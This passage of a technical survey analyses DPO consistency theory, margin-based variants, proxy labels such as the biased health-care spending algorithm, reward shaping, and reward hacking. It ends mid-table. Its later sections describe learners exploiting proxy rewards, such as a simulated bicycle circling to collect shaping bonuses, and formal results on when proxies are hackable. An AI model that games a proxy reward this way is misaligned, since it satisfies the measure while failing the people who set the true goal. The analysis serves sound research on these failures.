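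A network whose scores can be scaled up freely does not satisfy Mohri and Zhong's definition. If some function separates a pair by 0.01, multiplying its scores by 1,000 separates the pair by 10. The tie's surrogate excess is then at least 0.38, and it approaches 0.693 as the scaling grows. For such a class, the ceilings for an unrestricted learner apply again, with the minimizability gaps added. Mohri and Zhong say that language models naturally satisfy their definition, but elsewhere in the paper they rely on language models having unbounded scores, and both can't be true of the same class.

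The definition also fails whenever the number of prompts and responses is finite, as it is with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit. Each pair then has a largest possible score difference, and the smallest of these maxima is above zero. A useful bound therefore exists in principle, but if that smallest value is 0.01, the bound takes effect only when the surrogate excess is below about 0.0005. The theorem is best read as the limiting case of this practical problem, which arises when a network's weights or training time restrict how differently it can score two similar responses.

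### What the theorem does not show

In the example, the exact minimiser of the logistic loss still ranks the pair correctly, but a model whose training stops slightly short of the minimum is not guaranteed to. Shrinking the score difference from 0.01 to zero raises the loss, so minimising the surrogate does not encourage it, although Mohri and Zhong say in a summary for general readers that a model can "cheat" by making score differences vanishingly small.

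Mohri and Zhong also overstate their result in the abstract, where they write that minimising the surrogate loss to zero "can leave the true ranking error arbitrarily high". That is impossible for the logistic loss, which is at least ln 2, or about 0.693, on every misranked pair. The share of misranked pairs is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.693, so a loss of 0.069 means that at most 10 per cent are wrong. In the proof's example, the surrogate *excess* goes to zero but the loss itself stays near 0.693, which a developer would notice because a model that has learned nothing has the same loss.

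But the average loss can't always be made low. If people prefer one response in each pair 73 per cent of the time, the logistic loss can't fall below 0.58, and even at that minimum the bound allows up to 84 per cent of comparisons to be misranked.

The theorem also does not specify how common hard-to-separate pairs are. Suppose they make up 10 per cent of the data, with the same limit of 0.01 and β = 0.1. Getting all of them wrong instead of right adds 0.10 to the misranking loss but only 0.0001 to the logistic loss, an increase that would be easy to miss in a training curve. If they make up 0.1 per cent of the data, the same mistakes add only 0.001 to the misranking loss.

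### Keeping scores apart

The obvious remedy is to prevent scores from being close. Suppose every function in the class separates every pair by at least γ, and for each ordering of each pair, some function separates it by exactly γ. Mohri and Zhong prove that, under the DPO loss, the true excess plus its minimizability gap is then at most 1/(βγ) times the sum of the surrogate excess and its gap. With β = 0.1 and γ = 5, the coefficient is 2, so if both gaps are zero, a surrogate excess of 0.01 means the true excess is at most 0.02.

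The coefficient comes from comparing the lowest possible loss under each order for a pair that everyone ranks the same way. The loss is at least ln(1 + e^0.5) = 0.974 for the wrong order and can be as low as ln(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.474 for the right one, a difference of exactly βγ = 0.5. When people disagree about the pair, the surrogate excess and the true excess shrink by the same factor, so the bound avoids the square root that applies to smooth losses when scores can be close to zero.

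Few useful models could meet the condition. In DPO, the score is the log-ratio of the policy to the reference, so a margin of at least 5 between any two responses means that the policy changes their odds from the reference by a factor of at least 148. The margins also add up, so if a prompt has 100 possible responses, all at least 5 apart, the highest and lowest scores must differ by at least 495.

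A continuous model also cannot maintain the margin if its preference changes with the prompt. Suppose a formal answer is better for one prompt and a casual answer is better for another. As the input moves continuously from the first prompt to the second, the difference between the two answers' scores has to pass through zero. (Text is discrete, so strictly this applies to the vectors that represent the prompts inside a network.) Mohri and Zhong note that the bound therefore covers only models whose preferences never change with the prompt and models whose scores can jump, such as decision trees or networks with rounded outputs.

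They also prove that driving the DPO loss to zero removes all ranking errors on a finite set of pairs. The proof assumes that the preferences are certain and don't contradict each other, and that the model can order all the pairs correctly and scale up its scores without limit. With 1,000 equally common pairs, for example, one misranked pair adds at least 0.693/1,000 to the average loss, so a loss below 0.00069 means that every pair is in the right order.

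This guarantee applies only to the pairs counted in the loss, so new pairs may still be misranked. It excludes uncertain preferences, for which the loss can't approach zero. Scaling up the scores also moves the policy as far as possible from the reference, which the KL penalty is meant to prevent.

### Shifting the loss

Since a hard margin is impractical, Mohri and Zhong build the margin into the loss. The margin-shifted loss, Φ(w·Δh − γ), remains convex in the scores and penalises a correctly ordered pair until the score difference is well above γ. For the exponential loss, the shift only multiplies the loss by a constant, so it does not change the minimiser.

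Every misranked pair has a shifted loss of at least Φ(−γ), which gives

misranking risk ≤ shifted surrogate risk / Φ(−γ).

Theorem 6.2 states this as an H-consistency bound with coefficient 1/Φ(−γ), plus a term called the margin approximation gap. The gap is the average of each pair's lowest attainable shifted loss, divided by Φ(−γ), minus the average of the lowest attainable misranking loss. It is positive when the model can't reach the required margin, or when people disagree about a pair.

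The shift doesn't solve the one-pair problem. With β = 0.1, γ = 5 and a largest difference of 0.01, the lowest shifted loss is 0.9735 and Φ(−γ) is 0.9741. The gap is their ratio, 0.9994, and adding the tie's surrogate excess brings the bound to 1. The bound still guarantees nothing, but nearly all of it now comes from the gap.

Mohri and Zhong claim that this theorem proves a margin is necessary for consistency. But an upper bound for shifted losses doesn't prove that unshifted losses fail. The gap and the minimizability terms cancel, leaving only the inequality above, which also holds when γ is zero.

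A larger margin does not always tighten the bound. A correctly ordered pair with a score difference of 10 and β = 0.1 adds nothing to the misranking risk, but it adds 0.45 to the bound with no margin, 0.49 with a margin of 5, and 0.80 with a margin of 50. This is a reason to doubt the paper's advice to make the margin as large as stable training permits.

When score differences can't exceed some limit K, Mohri and Zhong compare losses by the ratio Φ(K − γ)/Φ(−γ), where a smaller ratio means a smaller bound for a model that gets every pair right. With K = 5, γ = 10 and β = 1, the ratio is 0.50 for the logistic loss, 0.30 for the squared hinge and 0.16 for the cubed hinge. They conclude that losses that rise more steeply for wrong answers give better guarantees. That ordering is correct for these values, but the ratio for the steeper losses rises towards 1 as the margin grows, rather than falling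 to zero as they say. For the cubed hinge, it is already 0.86 at γ = 100.

A margin also changes the policy when preferences are uncertain. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model and β = 1, a margin of 0.5 turns true reward gaps of 1 and 2 into fitted gaps of 1.28 and 2.42. If two responses are equally likely under the reference, the policy picks the better one 78 per cent of the time instead of 73 for the first gap, and 92 per cent instead of 88 for the second. The policy still ranks the responses correctly, but it moves further from the reference than it should at that penalty weight.

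### Margins that depend on similarity

A fixed margin requires the same separation between two phrasings of one answer as between a good answer and a bad one. Mohri and Zhong propose structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), which makes the margin proportional to a distance between the two responses. The distance can come from text embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, or the difference between their scores under a trusted reward model.

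In the main experiments, the margin is about 3.4 times the embedding distance and averages 0.7. Two responses at a distance of 0.05 get a margin of 0.17, while two at a distance of 0.4 get 1.36.

The paper motivates SA-DPO with a bound that weights each pair's loss by 1/Φ(−margin), but SA-DPO as defined omits that weight, so the bound doesn't directly cover it. The paper also warns that with a uniform bound, one pair of very similar responses makes the coefficient very large. But for the logistic loss, the coefficient never exceeds 1/0.693, or about 1.44.

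SA-DPO has a more basic mismatch with Theorem 4.3. The theorem's difficult pairs are those a model can barely separate, such as near-identical responses. SA-DPO gives these pairs a margin close to zero, so their loss is close to the ordinary DPO loss. This may be sensible if confusing two similar responses does little harm, but then the true loss is no longer the misranking loss, which counts every mistake equally.

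Similar text can also differ in ways that matter. Changing one digit can make a calculation wrong, and deleting one character can stop a program from running. Mohri and Zhong suggest using edit distance for code so that small syntax errors receive a smaller penalty than complete fabrications, but a user who has to run the code may see little difference between the two.

### What the experiments can establish

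In the synonym test, Llama-3-8B was trained on 100 synthetic pairs described as having the same meaning but different wording. Over five runs, DPO's loss levelled off at 0.170 with a score difference of about 1.70, while SA-DPO's loss fell to 0.003 with a difference of about 6.32. Mohri and Zhong interpret this as DPO creating a false preference to satisfy a margin, while SA-DPO relaxes the margin.

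The score differences suggest the opposite. Standard DPO has no margin, and SA-DPO's margin is never negative, so SA-DPO always requires at least as much separation as DPO. In the test, it pushed the synonyms almost four times as far apart. If the two responses are equally good, this is the worse result, even though the loss is lower. The average differences are positive under both methods, so the test doesn't show DPO producing the ties or reversals that the theorem allows.

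Another test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a margin of 1 and a restricted form of fine-tuning. Accuracy was 71.6 per cent for DPO, 94.5 per cent for IPO and 99.7 per cent for the cubed hinge. Mohri and Zhong do not say whether the pairs were new to the model. Because human raters often disagree, 99.7 per cent would be surprising on new pairs. The result may therefore mainly show how quickly the model fits its training data under each loss.

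The larger experiments compare DPO, SA-DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO with a fixed margin and no reference model. They train Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5-7B on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, both public preference datasets. The figures are the percentages of test pairs ranked correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, less similar half | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
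| UltraFeedback, more similar half | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| UltraFeedback, hardest fifth | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Argilla, less similar half | 77.4 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Argilla, more similar half | 72.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

SA-DPO does best in every row. Its average margin matches SimPO's, which makes the comparison between them fairer, although only one of them uses a reference model. Its largest gain over DPO is on the fifth of pairs that Mohri and Zhong call most ambiguous. If these are the most similar fifth of all test pairs, they make up 40 per cent of the more similar half, and DPO must beat SA-DPO on the rest of that half, by about 80 per cent to 76. SA-DPO also gains most over DPO on the pairs where their losses differ least, which is odd.

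Mohri and Zhong also measured how often the Qwen model's score difference exceeded a target margin on test pairs. The rate was 58.0 per cent for DPO, 63.0 per cent for SimPO and 72.3 per cent for SA-DPO. DPO's low rate is unsurprising because it was not trained to reach a margin. In a test of text quality, PairRM, a model that compares two responses, ranked SA-DPO's answers above DPO's on 58.5 per cent of 200 prompts. This is about 2.4 standard errors above an even split, which is fairly good evidence of an improvement by PairRM's standard. The comparison leaves out SimPO, which uses a fixed margin, so it doesn't show an advantage over that approach.

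These results support SA-DPO as a training method more than the theory behind it. Even if the theorem is irrelevant, a margin changes training because it keeps the weight on correctly ordered pairs high for longer. With β = 1, a pair whose score difference is already 1 has a weight of 0.27 under DPO and 0.43 with a margin of 0.7. To test whether the theorem's worst case occurs in practice, one would need to look for models with nearly minimal DPO loss that still misrank many hard-to-separate pairs.

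### When the policy class is too small

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how DPO with a limited policy class can reverse a preference even when training reaches the minimum, data is unlimited and people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

Each policy implies a reward function, as in the derivation of the DPO loss, so a policy class with few parameters can express only some reward functions. If the true one is not among them, DPO picks the reward function in the class that minimises

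Σ n(a, b) × KL(true preference between a and b, preference implied by the policy),

where n(a, b) is the number of times people compared a with b. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection of the true reward onto the set the policy class can express. The comparison counts act as weights, so changing them can change which policy is closest.

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1. Favoring B, the best response, requires a negative θ. But the policy can rank A above C only if θ is positive, which also ranks A above B.

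The results below are for β = 1. The first two rows show DPO with different numbers of comparisons, and the third shows the policy that reinforcement learning would find given the true rewards and the same one-parameter class.

| Method | θ | Probability of A, B, C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, A–C ten times as common as the others | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
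| Reinforcement learning with true rewards | −1.0 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 |

The reversal occurs once people compare A with C more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. DPO then makes the best response less likely than under the reference and lowers the average reward. Unlike in the 55–55–99 example, the Bradley–Terry model holds, so a separate reward model with a free score for each response would recover the right order from the same data. With accurate rewards, reinforcement learning can't reduce the average reward below the reference's, because the policy can always stay at the reference without penalty.

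Equal numbers of comparisons don't guarantee an improvement either. If the reference has θ = 2 instead of 0, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12. DPO with balanced comparisons then lowers the average reward from 0.90 to 0.87. B becomes slightly more likely, but C, the worst response, gains more probability.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to each response's score during training and discards the offsets afterwards. The offsets let the loss fit preferences that the policy can't express. Unconstrained offsets could fit all the preferences and leave the policy unchanged, so AuxDPO allows only offsets that would not alter the best policy in the class, at least for small changes from the reference policy.

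In the example, this constraint requires A and B to have the same offset. The true reward gap between A and B is −1 and the policy's gap is 2βθ, so a perfect fit requires βθ = −0.5. A shared offset of 1.5 for A and B then makes both gaps with C correct. The fitted θ no longer depends on how often people compared each pair. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5, which is in the right direction, but its average reward of 1.20 is well below the 1.42 from reinforcement learning. The two methods agree closely only when β is large and the policy stays near the reference, as the theory assumes.

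For a language model, AuxDPO uses two offsets for each training pair and enforces the constraint approximately with a penalty. Gopalan and colleagues tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult ten-option multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4 per cent correctly before training. After training on UltraFeedback, which covers other kinds of tasks, it answered 27.1 per cent correctly with DPO and 39.3 per cent with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro questions, it answered 46.6 per cent of held-out questions correctly with DPO and 52.0 per cent with AuxDPO.

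In tests of whether the model preferred the correct response, AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one. The experiments don't include training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning, which is the method AuxDPO is meant to match, so they can't show how much of DPO's shortfall comes from the limited policy class.

### How well trained models rank responses

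Although the misranking loss is hard to minimise, it is easy to measure. A developer who worries that a model with a low surrogate loss still makes ranking errors can count them on held-out pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the measured error rate is at most about 1.6 percentage points.

The number of pairs a model ranks correctly depends on which score the developer uses. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) counted a pair as correct if the model gave the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other. Most of the preference-trained models they tested ranked less than 60 per cent of pairs correctly on common datasets. On one dataset with several raters per pair, four models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, ranked 40 to 42 per cent correctly. Adjusting for length raised this to 53 or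 54 per cent. The adjustment matters because longer responses have lower probabilities and people often prefer them.

These figures are not misranking rates for the DPO loss, which uses the ratio of the policy to the reference. A policy can raise the preferred response's relative probability and still leave it less likely than the other one. The best policy satisfies

π*(preferred)/π*(other) = [π_ref(preferred)/π_ref(other)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β),

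where p is the share of people who prefer the first response. Suppose that p is 0.73 and the reference makes the other response ten times as likely. With β = 1, the best policy still makes it 3.7 times as likely, and this counts as an error even though the policy is optimal. With β = 0.1, the preference multiplies the odds by about 20,000 and easily reverses the order.

Chen and colleagues allow for this by calculating the accuracy of a perfectly trained policy. Its median over a range of β values was between 93 and 99 per cent without the length adjustment, and between 73 and 98 per cent with it, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the low accuracies. These ideal figures may be too high, though, because they come from limited numbers of raters, and the formula treats a preference as certain when all the raters of a pair happen to agree.

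The shortfall arises partly because DPO rarely reverses the reference's order. A reversal requires a score difference large enough to outweigh the higher probability that the reference gives the wrong response. If the reference makes the wrong response e^50 times as likely as the right one, which is possible for long texts, and β is 0.1, the loss on that pair must fall below 0.0067. At a loss of 0.1, the DPO score already orders the pair correctly, but the policy still gives the wrong response a higher probability.

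Accuracy on this measure is also an imperfect guide to text quality. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy and win rate rose together early in training but moved in opposite directions once the model was far from the reference.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the DPO score, known as the implicit reward, with explicit reward models. Explicit reward models compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Both kinds started from the same six language models and used the same data and logistic loss. The implicit rewards usually ranked new pairs less accurately, especially when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. They did about as well or better on mathematics and code, which were not the focus of the training data.

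Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how each score changes during training. Raising the implicit reward of one response may not raise that of a paraphrase, and can lower it, because the implicit reward depends heavily on the exact words. They also tested whether implicit rewards do worse because the model must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. On a task of finding a route that visits every point in a network once, the implicit reward identified correct routes 99.3 per cent of the time, against 98.0 per cent for the explicit one, even though the model never produced a correct route itself. The form of the score function can therefore change the ranking even when the loss and data are held fixed.

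A more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), tests reward models on diverse preferences. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B model ranked 55.4 per cent of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50. The explicit reward models Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 70.0 and 61.9 per cent. When picking the best of several responses, the DPO model was right 31.1 per cent of the time and the Skywork model 49.2 per cent. These models had different training data, so the differences can't be attributed to the implicit reward alone, unlike those in the controlled comparison by Razin and colleagues.

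## When the outcome itself is replaced by a proxy

Suppose a hospital has no reliable record of which patients had heart attacks, so it trains its model to predict which patients received a heart-attack diagnosis. This substitution changes what counts as a mistake, whereas switching from the hinge loss to the logistic loss changes how heavily the loss penalizes a mistake. Calibration doesn't correct for the substitution, because a calibrated surrogate leads to the best rule for predicting diagnoses, however poorly diagnoses track heart attacks.

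Let q′(x) be the posterior probability of the proxy outcome and c′ the threshold the learner applies to it. If the learner can use any rule, its decisions stay the same exactly when q′(x) − c′ and q(x) − c have the same sign at every observation x, ignoring ties.

For the doctor's three groups of patients, q is 0.02, 0.2 and 0.7, and c is 0.1. If their chances of a diagnosis are 0.01, 0.06 and 0.6, keeping the threshold at 0.1 leaves the ambiguous patients untreated, but any threshold above 0.01 and up to 0.06 restores the right rule. Now suppose doctors miss almost every heart attack among the ambiguous patients who are women, so these women's chance of a diagnosis is 0.005. The clear patients, who need no treatment, have a higher chance, 0.01, so no threshold gives the right decision for everyone. A suitable threshold exists only if everyone who should be treated has a higher q′ than everyone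 who should not. The order within each group doesn't matter.

### Labels flipped at random

Recording errors are the simplest case. If they flip 20 per cent of the labels at random, then

q′ = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

A threshold of 0.5 still works, because q′ is above 0.5 exactly when q is. A threshold of 0.2 would mean always acting, since q′ never falls below 0.2, so the learner has to raise it to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. The doctor's threshold of 0.1 has to rise to 0.26, because leaving it at 0.1 would mean treating everybody.

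Correcting the threshold requires knowing the flip rate. If errors flip only 10 per cent of the labels, a team that moves its threshold from 0.2 to 0.32 will act only when q is at least 0.275. A threshold of 0.5 needs no correction only if both kinds of error occur at the same rate. If records miss 40 per cent of heart attacks but contain no false ones, q′ is 0.6q, and a threshold of 0.5 on q′ requires q to be at least 0.83.

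Pairwise comparisons have a threshold of 0.5, so random flips don't change which item in a pair the majority prefers. They also leave the logistic order unchanged when all pairs are equally common, because they shrink every item's total win rate towards the middle by the same factor. But when flips reduce a 60 per cent preference to 56 per cent, detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons.

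A penalised policy is also distorted because it depends on the gaps between rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, true gaps of 1 and 2 become fitted gaps of 0.57 and 0.99, and no fitted gap can exceed 1.39, however strong the preference. The ratio between the first two gaps has changed, so no single adjustment to the penalty weight corrects both.

### What symmetric losses add

Random label flips can also change the order if the score function is restricted. Suppose responses have two features and the score is a weighted sum of them. In a quarter of pairs, the preferred response is ahead by 20 on the first feature and tied on the second. In another quarter, it is ahead by 1 on the first and by 5 on the second. In the remaining half, it is ahead by 1 on the first and behind by 1 on the second. Everyone agrees about every pair, and a score that counts only the first feature ranks them all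 correctly. With clean labels, driving the logistic loss towards zero leads to a correct ranking. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, the logistic loss is lowest at weights of about 0.082 and 0.130, which rank the responses in the last half of the pairs in the wrong order.

This happens because the flips add a term to the loss. For a margin t, the logistic loss of the flipped label is ln(1 + e^t), which equals ln(1 + e^(−t)) + t. With a flip rate of ε, the expected loss is therefore the clean loss plus εt, which adds a penalty for being right by a wide margin.

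Nishimori and colleagues avoid this with symmetric losses, which satisfy Φ(t) + Φ(−t) = K for some constant K. The expected noisy loss is then

(1 − ε)Φ(t) + εΦ(−t) = (1 − 2ε)Φ(t) + εK.

A loss is symmetric if its values at margins t and −t always add up to the same constant. With 20 per cent of labels flipped at random, the expected value of a symmetric loss is 0.6 times its value on clean labels plus a constant. Noisy and clean labels therefore rank all score functions in the same order, in any rule class, and the learner doesn't need to know the flip rate. The sigmoid loss is symmetric, as is the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at a margin of −1 to 0 at a margin of 1, but neither is convex. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − t, is both symmetric and convex, but it has no lower bound, so something else has to keep the scores from growing.

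Nishimori and colleagues extend the guarantee to flips that are more common when the better response comes second than when it comes first. They argue that swapping the two responses at random turns such errors into errors with a single flip rate. That works only if the order of the responses is unrelated to their content. In their motivating example, an annotator favours GPT-4. Suppose GPT-4's answer always comes first and is better in 40 per cent of pairs, and the annotator mislabels 40 per cent of the others. A reward that always favours GPT-4 by a fixed amount is then right on 40 per cent of pairs but matches 64 per cent of the labels. A symmetric loss is therefore lower for this reward than for one that always favours the other model, although the second reward is right on 60 per cent of pairs. Randomising the order before annotation corrects for a habit of picking the first response,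 but not for a preference for one model's style.

Their experiments flip labels independently of the pair, so they test the favourable case. In one, a network learned from 10,000 comparisons to rank images of handwritten digits, and the figures below give its accuracy at picking the larger digit. The others use the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the GPT-4o-mini judge described earlier, and their figures are win rates.

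| Loss | Digits, no flips | Digits, 40% flipped | Anthropic data, no flips | Anthropic data, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 58.3 | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 70.8 | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 68.8 | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The symmetric losses clearly help on the digits. With unlimited data, a flexible network should rank the digits correctly under the logistic loss too, so much of the logistic loss's decline probably comes from fitting the flipped labels during 100 passes over the data. For the language model, the sigmoid loss's lead over the logistic loss roughly doubles with noise, from 1.3 to 2.5 points on the Anthropic data and from 3.0 to 5.2 on UltraFeedback. On the noisiest Anthropic data, the ramp loss only ties with the logistic loss, and a DPO variant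 that corrects the logistic loss using the true flip rate does no better than plain DPO.

Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real errors depend on the pair, since annotators are more likely to confuse similar responses.

### Spending in place of need

When a proxy's errors follow a pattern, more data and a better loss only reproduce that pattern more exactly. The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted the coming year's medical spending from the previous year's insurance claims. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to its inputs, predictions and objective, and to the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

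The algorithm predicted spending well. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where the programme automatically identified patients for enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients. Although the algorithm did not use race as an input, equally sick patients fell on opposite sides of the spending threshold because it correctly predicted that the health system would spend less on some of them.

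To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, so a model that has to predict illness would probably raise the share by less.

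In a second experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models that differed only in the label they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that flared up. They tested the models on patients held out from training. Among the top 3 per cent by predicted risk, 14.1 per cent were Black under the total-cost model and 26.7 per cent under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was worse at predicting spending. The patients it selected accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for those selected by the total-cost model.

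Human review did little to raise the share of Black patients in the programme. Doctors could consider patients above the 55th percentile of the risk score, and 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled were Black. Random selection at each score level, with the same enrolment rates, would have given 18.3 per cent. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level would have given 26.9 per cent.

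The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It misses undiagnosed illnesses, and the sickest patients are not always the ones extra care would help most. Spending would also be easier to defend as a label if the programme's only aim were to save money. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to this case to examine how the choice of risk factors affects which patients are selected. When the label is biased, adding a feature isn't always an improvement. For example, living near a hospital might predict spending but not need, so using it could improve the spending forecast but worsen the selection of patients.

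### Managers and their measures

People also replace the outcome they are supposed to care about with a proxy. A firm that wants loyal customers may track a satisfaction score, and its managers may start to act as though the score were loyalty itself. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this surrogation in *Lost in Translation*. In two experiments, they found that surrogation was more common among managers who were paid on a single measure of a strategic goal than among those paid on several. They had predicted this from a psychological theory of attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one.

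Pay makes such behaviour hard to interpret, because managers whose bonus depends on a measure have a reason to raise it even if they know it is flawed. A later study, *Surrogation*, found that the presence of a measure is enough to produce the behaviour, even when no pay depends on it. It also supports the explanation that people do this because keeping the measure and the goal apart takes more thought than treating them as the same thing.

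Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) predicted and found that taking part in choosing the strategy reduces the effect (*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*). This and the result on multiple measures suggest two remedies that don't require a perfect measure.

Surrogation is a problem for anyone who infers priorities from decisions. A manager might approve projects that have at least a 30 per cent chance of raising the satisfaction score, while an observer plots the approvals against the chance of gaining loyal customers. If the chance of gaining loyal customers is always half the chance of raising the score, the observer sees approvals start at 15 per cent and overestimates how much the manager cares about loyalty.

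### Reward changes that leave the best policy alone

In a sequential problem, each action affects which situations (states) come next, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Designers often add extra rewards to guide the learner towards a distant goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a small example of how this can go wrong. A bicycle has to pass through four positions in a row to reach a goal worth 100, and each move between positions subtracts 1 from the total reward, so going straight there earns 100 − 3 = 97.

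If we now add a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, the direct route earns 106. But a move forward followed by a move back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. In an early experiment with a simulated bicycle, the learner similarly rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because the designers had rewarded progress without penalising retreat.

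The remedy is to take the bonus back when the bicycle retreats. Give each state s a potential V(s), and for a move from s to s′ add

γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, 9 for the goal and no discounting, a forward move gains 3 and a backward move loses 3. A detour again costs 2, as it did originally, and every route from the first position to the goal gains exactly 9. In general, the added terms cancel along the way, leaving an amount that depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does.

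Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding potential-based shaping terms to the reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, preserves the best policy. They also proved that any other change may lead to a worse policy unless more is known about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result to the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies. For the penalised policies used with language models, multiplying rewards can change the best policy, because a multiplier above 1 has the same effect as reducing the penalty weight.

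### How rarely a proxy reward is safe

A learner rarely reaches the best policy, so a designer might want the stronger guarantee that a policy change that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards unhackable if the two rewards never rank any two policies in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, so the pair of true and proxy rewards is hackable. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, it never reverses the true ranking of two sets of rooms. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally is also safe when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, that proxy wrongly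 ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the attic and the bedroom but never the kitchen scores 2 on both the true reward and the proxy that rewards those two rooms. A second robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom nine days in ten, scores 1.9 on the proxy and 2.9 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the two robots in the wrong order, even though both score close to its maximum.

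Skalse and colleagues prove that this is generally the case. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and small changes to the policy can shift those frequencies in many directions. Unless both rewards increase in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Over all policies, a pair of rewards is therefore unhackable only if one gives every policy the same expected value or both rank all policies in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the first possibility.) Positive rescaling and adding potential terms are safe because they preserve the order. The result also holds if we consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones.

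If the set of policies is finite and the policies don't all behave identically, there is always a proxy that is safe without being equivalent to the true reward. Modern learners adjust probabilities continuously, so this result gives little assurance about them.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The first claim follows from their theorem, but the second is too strong, as their own discussion of limitations suggests. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, and training may never move from one of those policies to the other. For example, if the cleaning robot starts out doing nothing, maximising the attic-and-bedroom proxy makes the house cleaner.

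*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition of hacking closer to what a developer cares about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and optimising it counts as hacking if the true reward falls below the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Suppose the base robot cleans each room with probability one half, for a true reward of 1.5. The attic-and-bedroom proxy has a correlation of 0.82 with the true reward, and maximising it gives a true reward of at least 2. The attic-only proxy has a correlation of 0.58, and a robot that maximises it by cleaning only the attic gets a true reward of 1, so only this proxy is hackable under the 2024 definition.

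### Optimising past the peak

A proxy can improve a policy at first and damage it later. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives three outputs with true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes in a spurious feature, which gives them rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output has the highest reward. Suppose that the reference model produces them 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the time. Reducing the penalty weight β then gives:

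| Policy | Probability of worst output | Average proxy reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
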